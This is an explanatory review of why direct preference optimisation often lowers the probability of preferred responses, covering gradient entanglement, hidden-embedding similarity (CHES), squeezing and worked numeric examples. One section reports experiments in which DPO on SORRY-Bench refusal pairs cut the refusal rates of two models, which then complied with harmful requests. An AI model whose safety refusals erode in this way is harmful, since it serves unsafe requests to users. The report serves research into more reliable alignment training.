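It is tempting to conclude that the winner falls whenever the two gradients are strongly correlated. The first row of the table contradicts this. The gradients $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.8 (the inner product divided by both lengths), yet the winner rises and the loser falls. Dividing the winner's condition by both lengths shows that the winner falls only if

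$$\cos(a, b) > \frac{\|a\|}{\|b\|}$$

The winner can fall only if the loser's gradient is longer than the winner's, because a cosine cannot exceed 1. In the $(1,1)$ and $(2,1)$ example, the cosine is 0.95 and the ratio of the winner's length to the loser's is 0.63, so the winner falls.

Yuan and colleagues report that the loser's gradient is often larger than the winner's in practice. They say one source of the imbalance is response length, since a longer response sums the gradients of more tokens. Another source is low probability. When only two next tokens are possible, the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the two logits has squared norm $2(1-p)^2$, which is 0.02 for a token with probability 0.9 and 1.62 for a token with probability 0.1. Preference training therefore tends to enlarge the loser's gradient as it lowers the loser's probability.

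Differences in gradient length may explain some of the patterns reported in 2024. SFT on the winners makes them probable and so shrinks their gradients, which would fit the sharper fall that Pang and colleagues saw after SFT. Gradient length could also explain why some runs change direction partway through, because the loser's gradient can grow until it overtakes the winner's. *ACPO* (2026) describes such a run for a model that takes images as well as text. Under standard DPO, the winner's implicit reward rose briefly and then declined steadily, while the loser's also fell. Neither experiment isolated gradient length as the cause, so this explanation is still an inference from the formula.

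Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) checked the condition more directly in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*. They derived the same two equations for infinitely small steps and tracked the cosine and the two gradient lengths during training. They found the cosine was typically positive. In Pythia-410M, DPO repeatedly violated the winner's condition, and both log-probabilities often fell at the same time. To save computation, they usually estimated the lengths from the parameters nearest the output. On Mistral-7B, this estimate closely matched the one from all trainable parameters.

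Which parameters are trained can determine whether the winner's probability rises, since a frozen parameter drops out of both gradients. In the single-token theorem, an extreme example, the winner's probability is guaranteed to rise when only the final matrix is trained, but not when the embeddings are trained too.

### Identical text after the point of difference

The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so its gradient is the sum of their gradients. The inner product of two responses' gradients is therefore the sum of the inner products between each token's gradient in one response and each token's gradient in the other. Much of this total can come from tokens that both responses contain.

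For example, the winner might be "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the loser the same sentence with "negative" in place of "positive". The words "It has a" follow the same context in both responses, so their gradients are equal and cancel in $a - b$. The words "sentiment based on my judgement" also appear in both, but they follow different text, so their gradients are similar but not equal and don't fully cancel.

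In *Smaug*, a paper from earlier in 2024, Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues had connected the winner's fall with pairs like this. They observed the fall when the edit distance between the two responses was small, meaning that only a few token edits would turn one into the other. Yuan and colleagues adopt an assumption from that work and calculate the change at each position. Their Theorem 3 concerns two responses of equal length that differ only in the token at position $m$.

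The theorem treats the logits at each position as the trainable parameters and lets one step change them in both responses together, to model how a real network shares parameters across contexts. If every context had its own logits, the loser's gradient could not affect the winner's later tokens, and each of those tokens would become more probable.

The assumption from Pal and colleagues concerns the tokens after position $m$. At each of these positions, the token that actually follows must be at least as probable after the winner's opening as after the loser's. Every other token must be no more probable after the winner's opening than after the loser's. Write $u$ for the model's next-token probabilities in the winner's context, $v$ for those in the loser's context, and $k$ for the token that follows. Up to a common factor, the changes in the winner's token log-probabilities are

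- before $m$: approximately 0
- at $m$: $1 - p(\text{winner's token}) + p(\text{loser's token})$, which is positive
- after $m$: $(1 - u_k)(v_k - u_k) - \sum_{j \ne k} u_j (v_j - u_j)$, which is zero or negative

The formula from the control case, applied to a single token, gives the change at $m$. (The theorem in the main text swaps the two probabilities, but the appendix proof uses the order given here.) After $m$, the assumption makes $v_k - u_k$ negative or zero and every $v_j - u_j$ positive or zero, so neither part of the expression can raise the winner's probability.

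Suppose that a shared token has probability 0.9 after "positive" and 0.7 after "negative", and that one other token has the remaining probability in each case. The squared norms are $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$ for the winner's copy and $0.3^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.18$ for the loser's. The inner product is $0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.06$. Because this is larger than the winner's squared norm and smaller than the loser's, both copies of the token fall, the winner's by $0.06 - 0.02 = 0.04$ and the loser's by $0.18 - 0.06 = 0.12$.

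If "positive" and "negative" are equally probable at position $m$, the winner gains 1 there. Ten later tokens like the one above would reduce its total gain to 0.6, twenty-five would cancel it, and fifty would leave the winner down by 1 and the loser down by 7. The theorem gives the direction of change at each position, but whether the winner's total rises or falls depends on how long the shared ending is and how strongly the first difference affects it.

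The result also depends on the assumption that the shared token is more probable in the winner than in the loser. If its probability were 0.7 in the winner and 0.9 in the loser, the two norms would swap, and both copies would rise, by 0.12 and 0.04. The assumption is reasonable when the model has already been through SFT on the winners, because that training makes each winner's continuation more predictable. There is little reason to expect it to hold for pairs in which the loser reads more fluently than the winner.

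Identical text before the difference can also affect the outcome, although its change is zero under the theorem. Yuan and colleagues show why in a second model, where only the final matrix is trainable and the responses differ only at their last token. The step raises the logit of the winner's last token wherever the hidden embedding resembles the embedding at the last position, now written $h$. At an earlier position where the winner's last token was a plausible alternative, the step lowers the probability of the token actually there. If the loser's last token was the stronger alternative, that probability rises instead. When the combined effect over the shared opening is larger than $\|h\|^2$, it outweighs the change at the last token, and the probabilities of both responses fall or both rise. A longer opening makes this more likely.

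### An experiment with sentiment labels

Yuan and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, using short tweets with a clearly positive or negative sentiment, such as "1 week to my Birthday!". The winner gave the correct sentiment label and the loser gave the opposite one. After SFT, the team ran DPO on versions of the dataset that differed only in wording.

| Version | Winner | Result |
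|---|---|---|
| Single token | "Positive" | Winner's log-probability rises; gradient cosine soon becomes negative |
| Short suffix | "Positive sentiment" | Winner falls; cosine is positive |
| Long suffix | "Positive sentiment based on my judgement" | Winner falls further; cosine is higher still |
| Prefix and suffix | "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement" | Used to compare the gradients of individual tokens |

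The label carries the same information in every version. Adding words that carry no preference made the winner's probability fall instead of rise, and adding more of them made it fall further. This is good evidence that shared text affects the winner's probability, because little else differs between the versions.

In a token-level comparison of one prefix-and-suffix example, the gradients of "positive" and "negative" had a negative inner product, while the gradients of identical words had much higher cosines, some close to 1. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the shared tokens cause entanglement and the contrasting ones protect against it. However, nearly parallel gradients lower the winner's probability only if the loser's gradients are longer.

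The experiment agrees less well with the exact inequality. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the inner product met their condition in the short-suffix and long-suffix runs, so the winner's probability should have risen, but it fell. They suggest that the first-order approximation is too loose. Another possible reason is interference between pairs, which the one-pair formula leaves out. "Positive sentiment" is the winner for half of the possible labels and the loser for the other half, so a training step on one statement can lower the probability of the winner for another.

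Shared wording also only roughly indicates which pairs are at risk. Razin and colleagues saw the winner's probability fall even in a single-token pair, where the two responses share no text. They instead use the CHES score, which measures similarity from the model's hidden embeddings.

### Measurements on larger models

For longer responses, Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the TL;DR summaries for one epoch each, with $\beta$ at 0.1. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. They did no SFT of their own beforehand, but the developers of both models had already fine-tuned them to follow instructions.

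Under DPO, the log-probabilities of both winners and losers on held-out pairs fell, and the losers' fell more. R-DPO, a variant that corrects for response length, produced the same pattern. IPO and SimPO used the average log-probability per token in these runs, and that average fell for both winners and losers. In most runs, the winner and loser curves also rose and fell together from step to step, which fits entanglement better than it fits a slow drift with a separate cause.

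Other losses behaved differently on the same data. SPPO, which pulls each log-probability towards its own target, raised the winners' log-probabilities and lowered the losers'. The winners' log-probabilities also rose under CPO, DPOP, RRHF and SLiC-HF, four losses that add a reward for the winner's own log-probability. Such losses weight the winner's gradient more heavily than the loser's, which makes the winner's condition easier to meet and the loser's harder.

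The probabilities of winner and loser are therefore more likely to rise together, as they did in one of the TL;DR runs. Chen and colleagues found that both tended to rise under CPO in Pythia-410M and Pythia-2.8B. In some CPO runs, the gradients of winner and loser were not strongly correlated, but the extra weight on the winner still raised the loser's probability.

Tajwar and colleagues had found that DPO raised the probability of winners and lowered that of losers in a Mistral-7B model trained on UltraFeedback, whereas both probabilities fell in the Mistral model trained on TL;DR. The two models differed in starting checkpoint as well as data, so the comparison can't identify the cause of the difference. It does show that the pattern can vary within a model family.

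Measurements from 2026 add evidence, mostly from older models. *Gradient-Gated DPO* reports that after DPO on Anthropic's dialogue preferences, Pythia-410M, a model from 2023, gave winners a log-probability 11.9 lower on average and losers one 26.4 lower. A fall of 11.9 makes a response about 150,000 times less probable. Chen and colleagues found that DPO lowered the probability of both responses over long stretches in Pythia-2.8B, more strongly than in the 410-million-parameter version. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba released in September 2024, the winner's probability fell gradually, and the effect was milder than in Mistral-7B.

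The fall can also slow without reversing, as it did in the GPT-2 Medium run after epoch 100. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* observes that the gradient weight of easy pairs approaches zero as their margins widen, so these pairs stop contributing.

The most recent language model in this group is Qwen2.5-7B, and the largest have about 8 billion parameters. The equations hold for models of any size or age, because they require only a small gradient step on a differentiable model. However, the cosine and the gradient lengths vary with the model, the pairs and the stage of training, and the published measurements cover only a narrow range of each.

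## Which pairs pull the winner down, and what rises instead?

Razin and colleagues found that the winner's probability also fell in pairs of single-token responses, which shared wording can't explain. They looked for the cause in how the model represents the two responses. Their analysis identifies the pairs that lower the winner's probability most and, for single-token responses, predicts which other tokens become more probable.

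### Hidden embeddings and token unembeddings

The matrix that turns the hidden embedding $h$ into logits has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The row for token $z$, written $W_z$, is called the token's unembedding. The token's logit is the inner product $\langle W_z, h \rangle$, so tokens whose unembeddings point the same way as $h$ get higher logits. The hidden embedding depends on the prompt and the tokens so far, but a token's unembedding is the same in every context. Tokens with related meanings tend to have related unembeddings.

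Suppose training uses one prompt, with a one-token winner and a one-token loser. A DPO step then changes the logits in two ways. It moves the hidden state $h$ in the direction $W_w - W_l$, the winner's unembedding minus the loser's. It also adds a multiple of $h$ to the winner's row of the unembedding matrix and subtracts the same multiple from the loser's row.

To keep the algebra manageable, Razin and colleagues treat $h$ as a parameter that training adjusts directly, an assumption known as the unconstrained features model. The winner's log-probability then changes at a rate proportional to

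$$\underbrace{\langle W_w - \bar W,\; W_w - W_l \rangle}_{\text{from moving } h} \;+\; \underbrace{(1 - p_w + p_l)\,\|h\|^2}_{\text{from changing } W}$$

where $\bar W$ is the average of all the unembeddings, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. The second part is the formula from the control case with separate logits, multiplied by $\|h\|^2$, and it is never negative. The first part can be. Multiplied out, it is

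$$(1-p_w)\|W_w\|^2 + p_l\|W_l\|^2 - (1-p_w+p_l)\langle W_w, W_l\rangle - \sum_{z \neq w,l} p_z\,\langle W_z, W_w - W_l\rangle$$

According to Theorem 1, either of the two subtracted terms can push the winner's probability down. The term with $\langle W_w, W_l\rangle$ does so when the winner and loser have similar unembeddings, and the sum does so when the unembeddings of other probable tokens align with $W_w - W_l$.

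By Theorem 2, the log-probability of each other token $z$ changes at a rate that is the sum of a term proportional to $\langle W_z, W_w - W_l\rangle$ and a term that is the same for all these tokens. The tokens whose $W_z$ has the largest inner product with $W_w - W_l$ therefore gain the most, whether or not they resemble the winner.

### Preferring "No" to "Never"

A three-token vocabulary is enough to show a winner losing probability to its opposite. Let the winner be "No", with unembedding $(-1, 1)$, the loser "Never", with $(-2, 1)$, and the third token "Yes", with $(1, 0)$. If $h$ is about $(2.08, 6.24)$, their probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The unembeddings stay fixed in this example, so a training step changes only $h$.

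The unembedding of "No" minus that of "Never" is $(1, 0)$. Moving one unit in that direction changes each token's logit by the first coordinate of its unembedding, which is −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". The probability-weighted average change is $0.8 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times (-2) + 0.1 \times 1 = -0.9$. For a small step, a token's log-probability changes in proportion to its logit change minus this average.

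| Token | Logit change | Rate of log-probability change | Probability at the start | After moving $h$ by 1 | After moving $h$ by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (winner) | −1 | −0.1 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| "Never" (loser) | −2 | −1.1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| "Yes" | +1 | +1.9 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.87 |

The loss improves throughout training as the odds of "No" over "Never" rise from 8 to 1 to about 22 to 1 and then 59 to 1, but most of the probability moves to "Yes".

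In this example, the first coordinate runs from denial to assent. "Never" is a stronger denial than "No", so moving away from "Never" and towards "No" also moves towards "Yes". "No" and "Never" have the same second coordinate, so it cancels in the subtraction.

The formula's four terms sum to −0.1, just below zero, so the winner's probability falls. The two positive terms are 0.4 and 0.5. The similarity of "No" and "Never" subtracts 0.9, which cancels them, and the alignment of "Yes" with the difference subtracts another 0.1.

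Real unembeddings have thousands of coordinates, so the difference between two of them can point in a direction largely unrelated to the winner's unembedding. Razin and colleagues split $W_w - W_l$ into a component parallel to the winner's unembedding and a component orthogonal to it. The orthogonal component was longer for every model and pair in their main one-token experiment.

### Why freezing the hidden embedding changes the answer

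Theorem 1 allows a falling winner, whereas the single-token theorem of Yuan and colleagues predicts a rising one, because freezing $h$ removes the first part of the rate. Razin and colleagues prove that with $h$ frozen and a single pair of one-token answers, the winner's probability never decreases at any point in training. (They use this to argue that the squeezing effect, in which pushing down an unlikely token raises already likely ones, does not fully explain why winners fall.)

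The "No" and "Never" example does the reverse, freezing the matrix and moving $h$. If the matrix could also change, "No" would rise, because the squared length of $h$ is about 43 and the second part would add $0.3 \times 43$, or about 13, to a rate of −0.1.

That calculation should not be applied to a full language model, because the theorem treats $h$ as a single free vector. In a real network, all the layers below the matrix help produce $h$, and a training step adjusts all of them. Together, these adjustments can move $h$ much further than the simplified model allows. The theorem therefore identifies what can lower the winner's probability, but not how strong the effect is in a given network.

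*ECHO* (2026) measures the effect of moving hidden embeddings directly. It takes a shift that preference training produced in the final hidden embeddings and adds the same vector to the base model's embeddings at every position, testing this on 200 held-out lists of responses. The shift included the component responsible for vocabulary collapse, a narrowing of the tokens a model uses, but it did not account for all of the likelihood displacement. Some of the winner's fall must therefore come from changes that differ between positions or responses, or from changes elsewhere in the model.

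### Training on one prompt

Razin and colleagues tested whole networks in the simplest setting they could. They took prompts from Persona, a dataset of statements that reveal a character trait, and used the statements about whether the ends justify the means. Each prompt asked whether a statement was something the model would say, and the model answered with one token.

They first trained three open models, OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, with SFT for one epoch on 1,000 such prompts. For each pair of answers, they then ran DPO separately on ten randomly chosen prompts, for 100 steps each with $\beta = 0.1$. They discarded any run in which the loss rose at some step, so that unstable optimisation could not explain a drop in the preferred response's probability.

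Earlier work attributed the fall in the winner's probability to limited model capacity, interference between many examples or tokens, or the SFT stage. In these experiments, the probability still fell when models with up to 8 billion parameters were trained on a single example with one-token answers. It also fell when the experiment was repeated without SFT.

| Model | Winner over loser | Largest fall in the winner's probability | Winner after 100 steps |
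|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 to 0.27 | 0.18 above its start |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | among the top three gainers in only one of eight runs |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.77 | 0.71 above its start |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | 0.84 above its start |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | never among the top three gainers |
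| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | 0.86 above its start |

The falls in the winner's probability, averaged over the runs, range from 0.21 to 0.96. Each is the largest fall between any two training steps, and the earlier step need not be the first. In four of the six cases, the winner finished well above its starting probability, so on average these four do not meet the definition of likelihood displacement. They still show that DPO can lower the probability of a one-token winner while the loss keeps falling.

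Whether a fall in the winner's probability is harmful depends on which responses gain. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if those responses are as good as the winner, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse. When "Yes" lost probability after being preferred to "No" in training, most of it went to other spellings, such as "yes" or "Yes" with a space in front, which a user would hardly notice. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes", the opposite of the preferred answer, rose by 0.40 on average within five steps. "Yes" was among the top three gainers in all eight stable runs.

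That surge was temporary. By step 25, " no", with a leading space, had gained 0.90, and by step 100, " no" and " No" had each gained about 0.4. The displacement was therefore catastrophic early in the run but benign by the end. The early stage may still matter in practice, because ordinary training uses each pair only a few times, not a hundred.

The opposite answer did not always rise. Without SFT, the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.40 in seven of ten runs that trained Gemma-2B to prefer "No" to "Never", but OLMo-1B shifted only towards other forms of "no". Llama-3-8B, trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", shifted towards "Maybe", "No" or "Never" only in single runs, and only at the start. These results suggest that training on similar pairs can move probability to an opposite answer, but they don't show that it usually does.

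### From single tokens to the CHES score

For longer responses, the hidden embeddings also affect which pairs are risky. The model predicts each token in a response from a separate hidden embedding, but uses the same matrix $W$ for every prediction. A change to $W$ that makes the loser less probable therefore also affects the winner, and the effect depends on how closely their hidden embeddings align.

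Theorem 3 adds up these effects as a weighted sum of inner products between hidden embeddings. The sum covers every pair with one embedding from the winner and one from the loser, and every pair within the winner. Each inner product has a coefficient between −2 and 2, which depends on the tokens at the two positions and the model's predictions there. When the coefficient is positive, a larger inner product pushes the winner's probability down if the pair includes the loser, and up if both embeddings come from the winner.

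In the three models and two preference datasets that Razin and colleagues examined, more than 69% of the coefficients were positive on average. They therefore replaced all of them with 1, which gives the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

Here $H_w$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the winner's tokens, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the loser. A higher score means that the model represents the two responses as more alike, relative to the squared norm of $H_w$. The score has the same form as the gradient entanglement condition for the winner's probability to fall, with summed embeddings in place of gradients. It depends on the model, so the same pair can be risky for Llama but harmless for Gemma.

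The CHES score leaves out the token unembeddings. A one-token winner and a one-token loser both start from the prompt's hidden embedding, so $H_w$ and $H_l$ are equal and the score is zero. It therefore can't distinguish preferring "No" over "Never" from preferring "Yes" over "No", although the one-prompt experiments produced different results for the two pairs. This makes CHES a measure for long responses, where the many hidden embeddings are likely to outweigh the first token.

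### Testing the score on ordinary preference data

Razin and colleagues computed the score for 5,000 pairs sampled from UltraFeedback, which takes one pass of the model over the data and no training. They ranked the pairs by score and took five subsets of 512: the lowest-scoring pairs, those around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the highest-scoring pairs. They trained a fresh copy of the model on each subset for one epoch and measured the change in the winners' average log-probability.

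For each model tested, the higher the scores in a subset, the more the probability of its winners fell. In the lowest-scoring subsets, that probability rose. The paper reports similar results on AlpacaFarm, and with IPO in place of DPO.

Two other measures of similarity failed the same test. One was the edit distance that Pal and colleagues had linked to falling winners, divided by response length. The other was the inner product of the two responses' final hidden embeddings. When Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs by either measure, the winners' probability rose in almost all the subsets, and the few falls were small.

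This does not refute the experiments by Pal and colleagues or Yuan and colleagues on near-identical sentences. UltraFeedback mostly pairs answers that different models wrote independently, so few of its pairs are likely to be similar enough in wording for edit distance to show the effect.

Response length is a more serious complication. The loser was often longer than the winner in high-scoring pairs and shorter in low-scoring pairs. This happens because the hidden embeddings of current models nearly always have positive inner products with each other. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products were positive.

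In the extreme case where every hidden embedding is the same unit vector, the norm of $H_w$ equals the number of tokens in the winner. A pair with a 10-token winner and a 20-token loser then scores $10 \times 20 - 10^2 = 100$, and swapping the two gives $20 \times 10 - 20^2 = -200$. The score changes only because of the responses' lengths, since their embeddings are equally similar in both cases.

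A longer loser also tends to have a longer gradient, which can pull the winner down on its own. Part of the score's success may therefore come from length. Razin and colleagues did not include the difference in length among the rival measures, so the test can't show how much CHES adds to simply counting tokens. For the refusal experiment they used a length-normalised version:

$$\overline{\mathrm{CHES}}(y_w, y_l) = \frac{\langle H_w, H_l \rangle}{|y_w|\,|y_l|} - \frac{\|H_w\|^2}{|y_w|^2}$$

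In the extreme case, this version is zero for both orders.

### Pairs from other prompts

CHES scores each pair separately, but training combines many pairs. Razin and colleagues extend the one-token analysis to a dataset in which every prompt has its own pair. A second prompt's pair changes the probability of the first prompt's winner in proportion to the inner product of the two prompts' hidden embeddings, multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the tokens. The inner product was positive for every two prompts they checked in the Persona data, so the sign of the coefficient usually determines whether the second pair raises or lowers that probability.

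In the example's first prompt, "No" has probability 0.8 and "Yes" has 0.1. If a second prompt's pair prefers "Yes" to "No", the coefficient for "No", the first prompt's winner, is $-1 + 0.8 - 0.1 = -0.3$. The second pair therefore lowers the probability of "No", as expected from a contradictory preference.

A pair that prefers "Yes" to "Sure" does not contradict the first pair. But if "Sure" has almost no probability at the first prompt, the coefficient is still about −0.1, because the training step on this pair makes "Yes" more probable there too. A winner can therefore lose probability because of pairs in which it doesn't appear.

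*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a similar effect in longer responses. After training on a single pair, responses similar in meaning to the winner also became more probable. When training combined several pairs, the gradient from one pair changed the probabilities of related responses in other pairs. The paper proposes this spillover as a possible reason why winners become less probable, but does not claim it is the main one.

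### Training a model to refuse

In ordinary preference data, it is hard to tell whether the responses that gain probability are better or worse than the winner. Razin and colleagues derive a formula for how the probability of any longer response changes, but they could not describe in general which kinds of response become more likely. They therefore trained a model to refuse harmful requests, a task in which outputs are easy to classify.

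The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 unsafe requests. Removing 15 that lacked suitable human-labelled responses left about 370 for training and 65 for testing. The models were Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most of the requests.

For each prompt, the model being trained wrote two responses, so the pairs were on-policy. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it became the winner. Otherwise a separate reward model chose the winner, though choosing at random gave similar results. The models already refused so often that more than 70% of the prompts produced two refusals, one of which was marked as worse.

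One epoch of DPO then lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. The winners' log-probabilities also fell. After training, the models complied with some requests that they had refused in both of their original responses.

The training's only goal was refusal, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness does not explain this result. The result also emerged quickly, since an epoch is roughly 12 updates with about 370 pairs and a batch size of 32.

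### What prevented the fall in refusals

Razin and colleagues tried three remedies.

| Training | Effect on refusals | Other differences from the original run |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores | Rate rose, by more than with the SFT term | About 18 pairs instead of 370 |
| All pairs, with an added SFT term for the winner | No fall in the rate | Weight of the term tuned for the highest refusal rate |
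| "Gold" pairs, each a human-labelled refusal over a human-labelled non-refusal | No fall in the rate, and winners became more probable | Responses from other models, and a lower learning rate |

The filtering result supports the theory most directly, since training on the filtered and full data used pairs from the same source and the same learning rate. Fewer pairs mean fewer updates, which would limit any damage but can't explain why refusals increased. However, the benefit required discarding at least 85% of the pairs, leaving about 55 at most. When more were kept, the refusal rate fell as it had with the full data.

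The gold data are weaker evidence that distinctness is what matters, because the gold pairs also differ from the original pairs in who wrote the responses. Razin and colleagues chose the largest learning rate that gave stable training for each dataset, and the rate for the gold data was one-fifth as large.

Most high-scoring pairs were ones a person would call similar. Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than pairs with one of each. When Razin and colleagues trained only on the pairs with two refusals, the winners' log-probabilities and the refusal rate both fell. Both also fell when they trained only on the pairs with two non-refusals.

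The second of these results does not fit the simple "No" and "Never" story. Refusals became rarer, even though one might expect them to gain when the winner and loser both comply with a harmful request and both lose probability. High similarity may therefore indicate which pairs destabilise a model, but not which responses gain probability.

The experiment covers one benchmark and two models from 2024, with 2 and 8 billion parameters. Both models refused most requests before training. Razin and colleagues do not claim that preference training generally has this effect. They point out that DPO has often improved models, which suggests that much displacement in general instruction-following is benign.

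### Later tests and objections

Later work supports parts of this account. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that DPO sharply lowered the log-probabilities of both winners and losers on test data. It attributes the fall to pairs of similar responses, which it says result from how developers generate current preference datasets. But it bases that explanation on earlier papers, including the one by Razin and colleagues.

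Filtering is more disputed. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) accept that removing high-CHES pairs can reduce displacement, but object that it also discards whatever the model could learn from those pairs. Their method instead identifies risky pairs by a small gap between the log-probabilities of the winner and loser. Two responses can be equally probable and still have very different hidden embeddings, so success with one criterion doesn't validate the other.

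*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) tested CHES filtering on a general task, which Razin and colleagues had left open. With Llama-3-8B and UltraFeedback, keeping 90% of the pairs gave alignment scores of 8.13 and 13.91, compared with 6.16 and 11.93 for keeping 50%. Discarding more pairs made the model worse, whereas in the refusal experiment filtering helped only when it discarded at least 85% of them. A threshold that works for one task may therefore not work for another. Computing the CHES scores took about 50 minutes on eight H100 processors.

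Other attempts to train refusals with DPO have had mixed results, and they differ too much from the original experiment to count as replications. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), DPO on carefully constructed pairs raised the rate of safe responses from 86.0% to 94.2% on WildChat, a set of real user conversations, and from 96.0% to 97.0% on BeaverTails, a safety dataset. As a familiar side effect, the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered fell from 91.8% to 80.7%.

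*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports no such success with a 1-billion-parameter Brazilian-Portuguese model. In one attempt, each pair set a good refusal against a harmful answer the model had actually given, so the two responses were clearly different. The training metrics were nearly perfect, but the model refused none of 16 held-out requests. Unlike the models in the SORRY-Bench experiment, this one complied with harmful requests to begin with. The test was small, but the result suggests that distinct pairs are not enough to make a model refuse if refusals were unlikely at the start.

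## How does pushing the loser down reshape the rest of the distribution?

Similarity between winner and loser helps predict which winners lose probability, but in some runs responses that resemble neither also become less likely. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) attribute this to the part of the update that pushes the loser down. When training lowers the probability of an already unlikely output in a softmax model, most other outputs also become less likely, and probability shifts to the output that was already the most likely. They call this the squeezing effect.

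### Lowering one output through a softmax

An output's log-probability is its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax's denominator. A step can therefore lower the loser's log-probability by reducing its logit or by raising other logits, which enlarges the denominator. Gradient descent does both. With a step size of 1, the logits change by

$$\Delta z_l = -(1 - p_l), \qquad \Delta z_i = p_i \quad \text{for every other output } i$$

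Every other logit rises by its own current probability, so the most probable output gets the largest boost.

Suppose a model chooses the next token from A, B, C and D, with probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05, and D is the loser. The last two columns of the table also include an upward push on C, the winner.

| Token | Start | Logit change, D pushed down | Result | Logit change, C also pushed up | Result |
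|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.19 |
| C (winner) | 0.05 | +0.05 | 0.03 | +1 | 0.13 |
| D (loser) | 0.05 | −0.95 | 0.01 | −1 | 0.02 |

When only D is pushed down, A's probability rises by 0.12, but D's falls by just 0.04. The other 0.08 comes from B and C, whose logits rise by much less than A's. If the step had lowered only D's logit, the probabilities of A, B and C would all have risen in the same proportion.

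For a small step, an output gains only if its probability is above a threshold:

$$p_i > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_l$$

The threshold is 0.485 in the example, and only A exceeds it. A peaked distribution has a large sum of squared probabilities and so a high threshold. If four outputs each have probability 0.25, the threshold is zero and every output except the loser gains probability. The threshold is also lower when the loser is probable. If A, B and C start at 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05 and the loser at 0.45, all three gain. Ren and Sutherland prove that the loser always falls and that the most likely of the other outputs always rises, but they describe the other effects as trends.

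Two common practices favour squeezing. Running SFT before DPO makes the model's predictions more peaked, and off-policy pairs often contain losers that the model would rarely have written. Ren and Sutherland found that longer SFT made the winners' probability fall more during DPO, as their account predicts.

### What the winner's own push cancels

DPO pushes the winner up whenever it pushes the loser down. The loser's push raises every other logit by that output's probability, and the winner's push lowers every other logit by that output's probability. If both pushes act in the same context, meaning the same prompt and preceding tokens, these changes cancel. The logit of C, the winner, rises by 1, the logit of D, the loser, falls by 1, and C's probability goes from 0.05 to 0.13. As in the control case with separate logits, the winner cannot fall.

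In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis that extends the paper, Ren (2025) accepts that squeezing cancels out in this case. Razin and colleagues had also made this point. Squeezing can lower the winner's probability only when the loser is pushed down in a different context and the effect carries over through shared parameters.

In longer responses, some of the loser's tokens follow text that never appears in the winner. In Ren's example, the winner begins "I think" and the loser "I don't believe". The two pushes on "I" cancel completely. At the next position, the model chooses between "think" and "don't" in a shared context, so the proportional changes cancel there too. But "believe" follows "I don't", which never occurs in the winner, so nothing offsets the push against it. That push shifts probability to whichever token was already most likely at that point.

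The 2024 draft obscures this because it approximates the combined gradient by cancelling the proportional terms, which cause squeezing, at every position. The thesis keeps the winner's and loser's terms separate.

### How the push carries over

Ren and Sutherland split the effect of one training step into three factors. If the step trains on a token in context $u$, the log-probabilities of all possible tokens in another context $o$ change by approximately

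$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid o) \approx -\eta\, A(o)\, K(o,u)\, G(u)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. $G(u)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits in $u$, which gives the direction and strength of the push. $K(o,u)$, the empirical neural tangent kernel, contains the inner products between the gradients of the logits in $o$ and those in $u$. It determines how much of the push reaches $o$. $A(o)$ subtracts the average logit change, weighted by the current probabilities in $o$, because a token's probability rises only if its logit rises by more than this average. For whole responses, the effects of all their tokens add up.

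If only the model's final matrix is trainable, $K$ multiplies every logit change by the inner product of the two hidden embeddings. Suppose this factor is 0.5 between two different contexts and 1 within each, and that both contexts have the probabilities in the table. In $o$, the winner's next token is C, and pushing C up there raises its log-probability at a rate of 1.44. Pushing D down in $u$ lowers C's log-probability in $o$ at a rate of 0.22. One such push has little effect, but seven together would outweigh the upward push on C.

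Ren explains real training in a similar way. The push from training on the winner is strong but local. Each loser elsewhere in the dataset has a weak effect, but there may be thousands of them, and their combined effect grows as training makes the losers less probable.

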